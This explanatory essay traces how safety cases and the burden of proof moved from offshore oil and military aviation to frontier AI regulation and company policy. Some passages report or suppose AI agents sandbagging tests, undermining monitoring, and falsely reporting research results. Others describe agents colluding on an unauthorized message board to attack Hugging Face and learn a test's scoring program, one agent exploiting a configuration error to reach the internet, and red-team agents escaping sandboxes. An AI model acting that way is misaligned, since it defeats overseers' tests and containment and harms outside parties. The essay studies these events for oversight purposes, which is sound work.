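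Later proposals have kept some of these ideas. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) includes estimates of the likelihood and impact of key risks among the things governments could require from frontier developers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites the affirmative safety paper alongside work from fields such as aviation on probabilistic risk assessment, the step-by-step method used in the example.

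A US policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have government agencies define levels of hazard for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and list the safeguards required at each level. It bases this system on how the government already classifies nuclear facilities and dangerous germs, and avoids numerical probabilities. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to verify the safeguards.

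It is easier to check whether a company has installed a required safeguard than whether its annual risk is below one in 10,000. But officials would still have to judge whether the safeguards at each level were strong enough. Under the proposal, they would test the levels against real incidents, which should help with kinds of failure that have already happened. For a catastrophe that has never happened, they would again have to rely on experts.

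## 1990 to 2026: safety cases, from oil platforms to frontier models

In 2023, Gary Marcus told the Senate that AI companies should have to present a safety case, which British law already required of offshore oil companies. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, dates the first formal ones to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Offshore oil operators had to start writing them after 167 people died on one platform.

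### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988, an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started fires that destroyed it. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. According to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, he blamed communication failures and weak management at Occidental, which ran the platform. Government inspectors had visited regularly, and Occidental had been prosecuted over some of the faults they found. But the inspectors had paid too little attention to how the company managed safety. Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, said only eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations.

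*Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) describes how the authorities had until then applied one rigid set of rules to every installation and enforced it by inspection. A platform could keep running unless an inspector found something wrong. Cullen recommended moving the burden of proof to the operators. Each operator would have to assess its own platform and present a safety case covering its management, its control of major hazards, and its plans for sheltering and evacuating the crew. A new platform could not start up until the regulator had accepted its case.

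Existing platforms kept operating while their owners prepared safety cases. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), a report by the Health and Safety Executive, which had become the offshore regulator, gives 30 November 1995 as the end of this transition. From then on, more than seven years after the fire, it was illegal to operate any platform without an accepted case. A government that wanted safety cases for AI models already in use would also have to decide how long to let them run without one.

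An operator had to show that it had reduced the risk of major accidents as far as was "reasonably practicable". *Explaining “Safety Case”* (Hopkins, 2012), a talk written for American regulators, describes the leading legal interpretation, which requires any effective precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk. Unlike a risk threshold, this test requires an operator whose risk is already low to install a cheap valve that would lower it further.

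Hopkins contrasts this with a dispute in the United States. In 2009 federal officials proposed fining BP $87 million for failing to make certain improvements at its Texas City refinery. BP objected that one of the standards at issue, for relief valves, was only a recommended practice, and that most American refineries did not meet it. Under the British rule, BP would have had to show that it had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk, so this objection would not have helped much.

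HSE estimated that the British system would cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Nine of the 21 companies surveyed said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report. HSE found evidence of a "substantial reduction in risk", but this came from risk calculations in a limited number of the companies' own safety cases, so it was weaker evidence than a fall in accidents would have been.

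### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression system. The Nimrod had a safety case, which had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to an official review quoted in the London Review of Books.

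Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who later became a judge, led the review and published it in 2009. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the military left the document entirely to the aircraft's original manufacturers. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base took no part, and few knew the document existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40 percent of the risks still needed proper attention, including the one that later destroyed the aircraft.

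The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's judgment that the safety case therefore became a "tick-box" exercise. Thirty years of flying is good evidence about common faults but weak evidence about a rare, catastrophic one. Over that time, engineers had also modified the aircraft, its parts had aged, and the air force had begun using it more heavily, so part of the record was from when it was almost a different aircraft.

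Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, but he wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that the people writing them would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to a presentation by the UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator it set up in response. Hopkins emphasizes that no outside regulator had examined the Nimrod safety case, and says that a safety case may be worthless without such scrutiny.

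### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case begins with a top claim, for example that a railway's new signal controller will not cause a collision on a particular line. Nobody can check such a broad claim directly. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method in which the safety case's author breaks the top claim into narrower subclaims until each one can rest on evidence, such as a test result, a proof or an expert's opinion.

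One way to do this is decomposition, which divides a claim into parts. The railway supplier might argue that the controller detects every train, never gives two trains the same stretch of track, and turns the signals red if the power fails. Together these support the top claim only if the list is complete. Another is substitution, which replaces a claim that nobody can check with a similar, checkable one. The supplier might replace a claim about real operations with one about 30,000 successful simulated operations. This works only if the simulation resembles the railway. The author writes such assumptions next to the steps that depend on them.

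The safety case also lists "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. If the laboratory never simulated a power cut, that is a defeater for the claim that the signals turn red. The supplier can run the missing test, add a safeguard or make a weaker claim.

An accident at Warsaw in 1993 shows how a substitution can fail. Jackson's *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* gives a simplified account. Reverse thrust slows a plane after landing, and the designers of the Airbus A320 wanted to stop pilots from using it in the air. Their software allowed it only when the wheels were turning. On a wet runway, the plane slid without its wheels turning, so the software blocked reverse thrust and the plane ran off the end. If the designers had written the requirement as "the aircraft is on the ground", someone might have questioned whether turning wheels were a good enough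 sign of that.

Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks an outside examiner should be able to check a case with much less effort than it took to build. Whoever writes the case therefore has to state every assumption and leave no gaps for the examiner to fill by intuition. He also wants developers to write the case as they build the system, so they can choose a design that is easier to argue for. Darlington's builders could not do this because their code was already finished. AI developers could start earlier, but they do not yet know how to train a frontier model whose inner workings are easy to check.

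### A safety case for a model's cyber abilities

Goemans and colleagues worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and the British government's AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. They wrote a template for arguing that a model cannot give attackers dangerous help. Its top claim is that releasing the model would not create an unacceptable cyber risk. They set no numerical limit on that risk because they thought nobody could yet reliably measure a frontier model against one.

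The template first divides all possible attacks into conventional and novel ones. A developer cannot test a model's ability to carry out an attack that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks it instead has to show that it will watch for them, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters for this part of the argument. An attack might do its damage before anyone can respond, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product (and cannot withdraw published parameters at all).

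For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of an attacker, a method and a target. The template works through one example, in which a person with some technical skill but no security expertise wants to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The subclaim is that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer starts with the least demanding attacks because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. That inference is usually reasonable for people, but models can be good at some hard tasks and bad at easier ones. The developer may also miss a method of attack that governments have kept secret.

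Testers cannot let volunteers attack a power grid, so they use "capture the flag" exercises instead. Someone hides a string of characters, the flag, in a computer system, and the player has to find it by using a security flaw. One set tests whether the player can discover flaws, and another tests whether they can exploit them.

Suppose a set contains 100 exercises (these figures are invented). Non-experts with an internet search engine solve 10, and apprentices solve 40, so the developer sets the limit at 40. Non-experts using the new model solve 22, which is below the limit, so the subclaim holds.

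But the model more than doubled the non-experts' score. If thousands of people gained that much, they might carry out many more small attacks even though none reached the apprentice's level. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template considers how skilled attackers become and not how many attacks they make. Paid volunteers may also give up sooner than real criminals would. And a company under pressure to release its model might choose exercises the model does badly on, so Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders check the choice.

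The testers also have to find out how well the model can perform at its best. They try different instructions, connect the model to tools such as a web browser, and train it further on examples of the task. If somebody builds better tools six months after release, and non-experts using the same model then solve 45 exercises, the subclaim is false. A developer can guard against this by setting the limit well below the level at which it expects real danger. Even so, a government attacker might improve the model with a private collection of software flaws that the testers never had.

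Parts of the template are already out of date. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought existing models were very unlikely to be able to hide their abilities during tests, but Anthropic has since warned that its models might. The template also covers only models that help human attackers, because Goemans's team considered it speculative that AI systems would carry out attacks on their own. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no outsider had asked them for help. A developer could have supported every subclaim about non-experts and still missed that danger.

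### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

The cyber template makes an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues chose this argument because it was the simplest and best understood, and because developers already relied on it, often without writing it down. Buhl and colleagues also used it when they sketched an early safety case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), but they did not claim that such a case would be enough.

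In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues listed inability first among four kinds of argument and expected developers to move on to the other three as AI systems became more powerful. A control argument holds that measures around a system, such as monitoring and limits on its access, prevent it from causing a catastrophe. A trustworthiness argument holds that the system will behave well even though it could cause great harm. Parnas used the word "trustworthiness" more broadly. In a deference argument, the developer relies on other AI systems, whose advice is credible, to judge that the system is safe.

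Even if people defer to AI advisers because a model is too complex for them to assess, somebody still has to show that the advisers deserve to be believed. A developer can measure how often the advisers are right about questions that people can check, but it cannot easily do this for the most important question, whether a new model would cause a catastrophe. If a company trained the advisers in much the same way as the model they are judging, they may share its faults. So the developer also needs a safety argument for the advisers, and that argument cannot rely on deference forever.

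### After inability

In August 2026 OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level may be able to cause severe harm if someone misuses it, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI classified the model as Critical in September. A developer cannot plausibly argue that such a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, so its safety case needs a different argument.

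The burden of proof is much heavier when a developer must show that a model won't misuse a dangerous ability than when it must show that the model lacks the ability. Suppose a model with the ability would succeed at a test attack at least one time in five. If a model fails 14 times in a row, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it lacks the ability, provided they brought out its best performance. If the model has the ability, showing with the same confidence that it will misuse it less than once in a million opportunities takes about three million trials without misuse, because a model that usually behaves well may still make rare exceptions. Even those trials are weak evidence if the model can recognize a test.

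Developers therefore need evidence of why a model behaves well, not only that it has. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) tries to build this kind of safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would train the agent through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides which has the better argument. In theory, this rewards honesty because a false statement gives the opponent something to attack.

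The case depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debating, doing well in debates means that it is mostly honest, it will not become much less honest while in use, and its work is of a kind where some errors do no serious harm. The developer would keep training the agent during use to support the third claim.

A developer could test the first claim fairly directly by watching debates. The second is much harder to test, since an agent might learn to win with false statements that neither its opponent nor the judge can expose. The fourth claim makes the argument easier by lowering the standard. A research team can repeat an experiment if an agent misreports one result, whereas an agent that controlled dangerous equipment might cause serious harm with a single mistake. The sketch is meant as a list of research problems to solve before the argument becomes convincing.

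Anthropic began from a similar position in the safety case sketches it published in 2024. It imagined a model, hypothetical at the time, that might be able to cause a catastrophe and might also be able to deliberately do badly on tests or undermine monitoring, with the developer unable to rule out either ability. Such a developer must make its case without taking its own test results at face value.

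### Putting a number on the argument

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as either true or false, but they expect real developers to be more confident in some claims than in others. They suggest that later research give each claim a probability and work out the effect on the top claim.

Small doubts add up quickly. Suppose a safety case needs 20 claims to be true, and each is 98 percent likely. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 67 percent. They probably are not independent, because several may rest on the same test results. The chance is 98 percent if the claims are either all true or all false, and 60 percent if no two can be false at once. Even someone who correctly judges the probability of each claim therefore cannot say much about the whole case without knowing how the claims are related.

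A developer could also offer two separate arguments for one claim, but these can fail together, just as separately written programs can. If one argument is that the model lacks an ability and the other is that it would not use that ability, both may rely on tests that the model can recognize as tests.

Offshore operators have decades of experience with figures like these. Many managers in HSE's survey found risk calculations useful for ranking hazards and planning maintenance, but some doubted the totals. *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment & Preparation of Offshore Safety Cases* (Wendes, 1992) describes similar doubts at BP. Wendes, an engineer there, warned that risk numbers "can look very imposing, comprehensive and authoritative" while people lose sight of the assumptions behind them. BP was not yet confident that it could calculate how people would behave in an emergency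 or how smoke would get into a platform's refuge, even though the inquiry had shown that smoke in the living quarters was one of the main dangers on Piper Alpha.

For AI, too, the numbers are probably more useful for finding weak points in the argument than for judging the whole case. If the overall probability falls sharply when an examiner doubts one claim, the developer knows where to look for more evidence. An oil company can at least start from records of leaks and failed valves, while most of the probabilities in an AI safety case would be somebody's opinion.

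### Reports that developers have published

Developers have begun to publish arguments of this kind about real models. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work or safeguards in a way that later led to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall judgment, but disagreed with some of Anthropic's reasoning.

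That disagreement is useful to readers, since two groups can reach the same conclusion for different reasons and one of the reasons may be bad. But the review did not put the burden of proof on Anthropic as Cullen's rule had put it on oil companies. Customers had been using Claude Opus 4 for about five months when the report came out, and METR could criticize the argument but had no power to reject it and take the model out of use. Hopkins makes the same distinction between American and British regulation of dangerous industries. Companies in both countries had to analyze their hazards, but in Britain a regulator also had to accept the argument before work could begin.

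A developer may also need a safety case for an earlier decision, whether to train a model at all. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that more capable models are riskier to develop and test internally, and it was holding back its largest planned training run while it studied smaller ones. The next month it published a post on the subject, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

A safety case for training has to describe a model that does not exist yet. Smaller models trained in the same way are the natural source of evidence, but this evidence is weak because the developer wants the larger model for abilities that the smaller ones lack. The developer could instead argue for one stage of training at a time and test the model before continuing. This would rely less on prediction, but the developer would still need to show that the model could do no serious harm between tests.

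Offshore law already treats a safety case as ongoing. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, engineers should start one when they begin developing a system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so an examiner might still be reading the safety case for one model when the next comes out.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

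Nancy Leveson, who had looked for hazards in Darlington's shutdown code, criticized safety cases in a 2011 report. She argued that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and miss the flaws, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could do harm instead. Her own search at Darlington found no hazard but led to changes in the code.

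The Nimrod case fits her description closely. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases argued that equipment was safe instead of examining why it might not be. He also distrusted the diagrams, some of them yards long, that engineers used to lay out their arguments. A diagram that begins with the goal of showing an aircraft is safe encourages people to fill in the boxes below it, and its size can make a weak argument look thorough.

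One reply is that someone other than the company should judge the safety case. Hopkins cites Leveson on the need for independent challenge, but he thinks a good regulator can provide it. The regulator's staff must be able to argue with a company's experts as equals, and he says governments would have to pay them far more than inspectors usually earn. They must also visit the site to check that the safeguards described in the safety case exist. AI companies employ most of the people who could do this work for frontier models, so independent review depends on whether governments can hire some of them.

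Another is to pay people to attack the argument. In the cyber example, a separate team could receive full access to the model, try to raise the non-experts' score from 22 to more than 40, and earn a bonus if it succeeded. This would give the team a reason to find flaws that the people who wrote the argument would prefer not to see. Haddon-Cave cites Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, who observed that organizations often have people who can write a safety case but nobody able to challenge it. The attackers would also need enough time, because a failed attempt lasting two days would be weak evidence for the argument.

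A developer can also state in advance what would make the case fail. If it commits to the limit of 40 before testing, it cannot later claim that 45 was acceptable. Listing defeaters helps in the same way, but authors will leave out any danger they have overlooked, so outsiders need to be able to add to the list.

Someone has to act when one of these conditions is met. In the North Sea, an operator breaks the law if it keeps a platform running without an accepted safety case. In the cyber template, the developer itself is supposed to take its model offline, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledged that it would have strong reasons not to.

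## 2024 to 2026: what laws and companies required before release

When State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California in February 2024, no American AI developer faced a rule like Britain's offshore law. Under early versions of the bill, developers of the largest models were to make a claim about safety before they began training. Legislators weakened that claim twice before the governor vetoed the bill, and the state laws that followed left it out. Meanwhile, some companies applied a similar rule to themselves.

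### How SB 1047's standard of proof changed

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzes the March version of the bill, which contained the original requirement. Before training a large model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters much easier to cause, such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a safety margin and allow for people who might later modify the model. It then had to certify its conclusion, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

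A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it first had to protect the model from theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol that included tests. After training, it would run the tests and could try again to make the determination. If it failed again, it needed safeguards before release. The bill prohibited training or release only if an "unreasonable risk" of a disaster remained, so doubt about what a model could do added duties but did not by itself stop the project.

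No official had to approve the determination. The state office would review certificates afterward, and signers had a personal reason to be careful because they could be charged with perjury.

On 5 June 2024, legislators changed the standard in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) from "reasonably exclude the possibility" to "provide reasonable assurance". They added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Opponents still said that developers would have to prove every possible use of a model safe, which a group of Caltech researchers called "virtually impossible". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* objects that the bill required much less, and suggests that the false claim probably helped get the standard removed. The opponents were right that it is hard to discover everything a model can do. But a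 developer that could not give the assurance would have had to add safeguards, which is much less drastic than they implied.

A California Assembly committee then proposed to drop the exemption for models that developers had declared safe and to add outside audits. In August, amendments replaced the bill's "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care". Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains that the standard changed because models can behave in unexpected ways and developers could not foresee every harm. Reasonable care, the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, is also the most common standard in American liability law.

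The new wording changed the claim a developer had to support from reasonable assurance about the model to reasonable care in its own conduct. A developer that ran the best available tests and matched its competitors' safeguards would probably have taken reasonable care, even if its testers still could not tell whether the model would help a novice build a biological weapon. It could not have given reasonable assurance. The final bill told courts to consider how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of similar companies, so the duty would have been easier to meet if standards across the industry were low.

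The change also meant that the state would have lost if the evidence was unclear, because in an ordinary lawsuit the side that sues has to prove its case. California's attorney general would have had to show that a developer had been careless or had released a model despite an unreasonable risk. According to Calvin, the August amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury, and allowed fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

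The version that the California Legislature passed at the end of August still required a lot of work before release. A developer had to assess whether its model could cause or materially enable a disaster, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, or use it internally for anything except training and evaluation. From 2026, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year. But the developer had up to 30 days after release to send the attorney general its signed statement, so the state might not have seen it until the public was already using the model.

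Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

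Newsom was right that computing power is a poor measure of danger, although, as with Altman's licensing threshold, a developer at least knows the figure before training. Newsom's request for empirical evidence left some of the burden of proof with those who wanted regulation. Like developers, they would find it hard to measure the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

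A year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

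The developer chooses the tests and decides which results are good enough. The law requires it to follow its own framework and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company could therefore report that its tests were inconclusive and release the model the same day, unless its framework required it to wait. It could also change the framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

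The phrase "burden of proof" appears once in SB 53, in a clause on whistleblowers. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their punishment, the company must present "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished them anyway. The law sets no such standard for a company's claim that a model is safe.

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), the bill prohibited the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or a model's own criminal conduct.

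Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The objection is partly fair, because a developer cannot easily know which risks a court would consider unreasonable. Lawmakers could have set a more exact limit or listed required safeguards, but they brought the law closer to California's instead. The final duties listed in Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) do not include a ban on risky releases.

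The final RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules, including new reporting requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) reports that the amendments made the law easier to apply by removing a requirement that any harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

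Neither state requires anyone to approve a model before release. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An audit can show that a company has broken its promises, which may not be clear from the company's own report. But if the promises are weak, a company can pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts more of the burden on developers. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. If a developer trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the law presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it carries the burden of proof. It must support its argument, and the model stays in the stricter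 category unless the Commission agrees.

The developer of a model in that category must run evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It does not need permission to release the model.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that signs its safety chapter decides beforehand what level of risk it will accept, with a margin for error, and proceeds with development or release only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. This is close to affirmative safety, except that each company sets its own limits, whereas Wasil and colleagues wanted regulators to set them.

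The company also sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release, though the code allows a delay of up to 15 business days in some cases. The office can question the company's reasoning, but the company does not need its approval to release the model. The AI Act gave the Commission power from August 2026 to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing. The Commission therefore has to act to stop a model, whereas a Canadian reactor could not run without the nuclear regulator's approval.

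### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

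The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the accord's text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is a narrower question than whether the model is safe, because a monitoring system may work as intended and still miss a kind of attack its designers never considered. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will develop standards at regular meetings.

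The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Its text says governments may later turn its steps into law. It sets no risk threshold and does not require a company to hold back a model if the auditor finds a fault.

None of the rules in this table makes a developer wait for a regulator's approval:

| Rule | What the developer must show | To whom | When | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
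| SB 1047, March 2024 version | The model has no hazardous capability and is not close to one | Its own officers, who certify this to the state | Before training, or after tests | It must add safeguards, and may not train or release at unreasonable risk |
| SB 1047 as passed, then vetoed | It took reasonable care, and no unreasonable risk remains | The attorney general, or a court | Before training and release, with a statement up to 30 days after release | It may not release the model; fines only after harm or an imminent threat |
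| SB 53 | It has assessed catastrophic risk and followed its own framework | The public and a state office | By release | Fines up to $1 million for breaking the rules, but no set response to an uncertain risk |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | The public and a new state office | Before release, from 2027 | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million, but no set response to an uncertain risk |
| EU AI Act | It has assessed and reduced systemic risks | The European Commission | Throughout the model's life | Fines, and possibly a request to withdraw the model |
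| EU code of practice | Risks are acceptable by its own criteria | Itself, with a report to the AI Office | Before going ahead | It must reduce the risk or hold the model back |
| White House accord | Its controls work as intended | An outside auditor and its own directors | During training and use | It promises to fix the problem |

### When companies could not rule out a danger

Some developers had written stricter rules for themselves. Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become more demanding as models become more dangerous. Under the policy it followed in 2025, Anthropic had to treat a new model as having crossed a danger threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

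Anthropic applied this rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it said that it had not determined whether the model crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its tests had clearly ruled this out for earlier models but could not for Claude Opus 4. It therefore released the model with ASL-3 protections, which included stronger security against theft and programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

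OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. The company wrote in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still rated the system "High" for biology as a precaution and added the required safeguards.

These decisions work much like the March 2024 version of SB 1047. The developer has to show that a danger is absent or add extra safeguards. Adding them unnecessarily does fairly little harm, which helps to explain why companies accepted the rule. If Claude Opus 4 was harmless all along, Anthropic spent money on security it did not need and blocked some biologists' legitimate questions, but it could still release the model.

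Companies then need evidence that the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic and OpenAI each made that judgment themselves, using their own tests and work by outside experts, and no outsider could block the release.

OpenAI faced a more serious doubt in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This time the company paused internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls, Reuters reports in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, and it planned to let only a small group of testers use the model's full cyber abilities. It began releasing a more restricted version two days later, less than four weeks after announcing the doubt.

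### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A company can respond to doubt with safeguards only if it has adequate ones. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked them. In February 2026 it replaced the policy containing that pledge with a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

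Under its old pledge, Anthropic would have stopped if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. Under the new policy, the consequences of failing to show this can depend on what other companies are doing. With the same evidence about a model, Anthropic could pause in one case and continue in another because a competitor had caught up.

The argument for the change is reasonable: if the most careful company stops and the others continue, developers that take fewer precautions may still release equally dangerous models. But every company in a close race can make this argument, and if they all act on it, none of them stops. A rule that applied to all of them would avoid this problem, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains one.

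The new policy relies more on publication. Anthropic now sets out its plans in Frontier Safety Roadmaps and its assessments in Risk Reports, which can help outsiders criticize its decisions. In legal terms, the company has kept much of the burden of production but made it less clear that the decision will go against it if its evidence falls short.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 11 July 2026, OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

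METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

The harm came from a test meant to help a company decide what was safe, not from a release. Most of the rules above impose their main requirements at release. SB 53 does require large developers to send California a summary of risks from internal use every three months, but that is too slow to prevent a three-day attack. Even SB 1047's ban on using a dangerous model exempted training and reasonable evaluation, although the bill also required security measures before training began.

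It is also unclear whether SB 53 would treat such an attack as a "critical safety incident" that a company must report. Most of the law's definition depends on death, injury or catastrophic damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. SB 1047's broader definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

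### OpenAI's pauses and the evidence for resuming

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. The pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

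On 20 September, three weeks after that run started, another agent, a research model, used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. It also reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

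This put a burden of proof on OpenAI, since training would stay off until the company had a reason to restart it. But OpenAI also judged whether it had met that burden, and "confident" is a loose standard. The company did not specify beforehand which tests the new safeguards had to pass or how many failures it would accept.

To collect evidence, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws in software it used and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. The company said the agents also escaped, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate when they should have been isolated. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and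 resumed training on 1 October.

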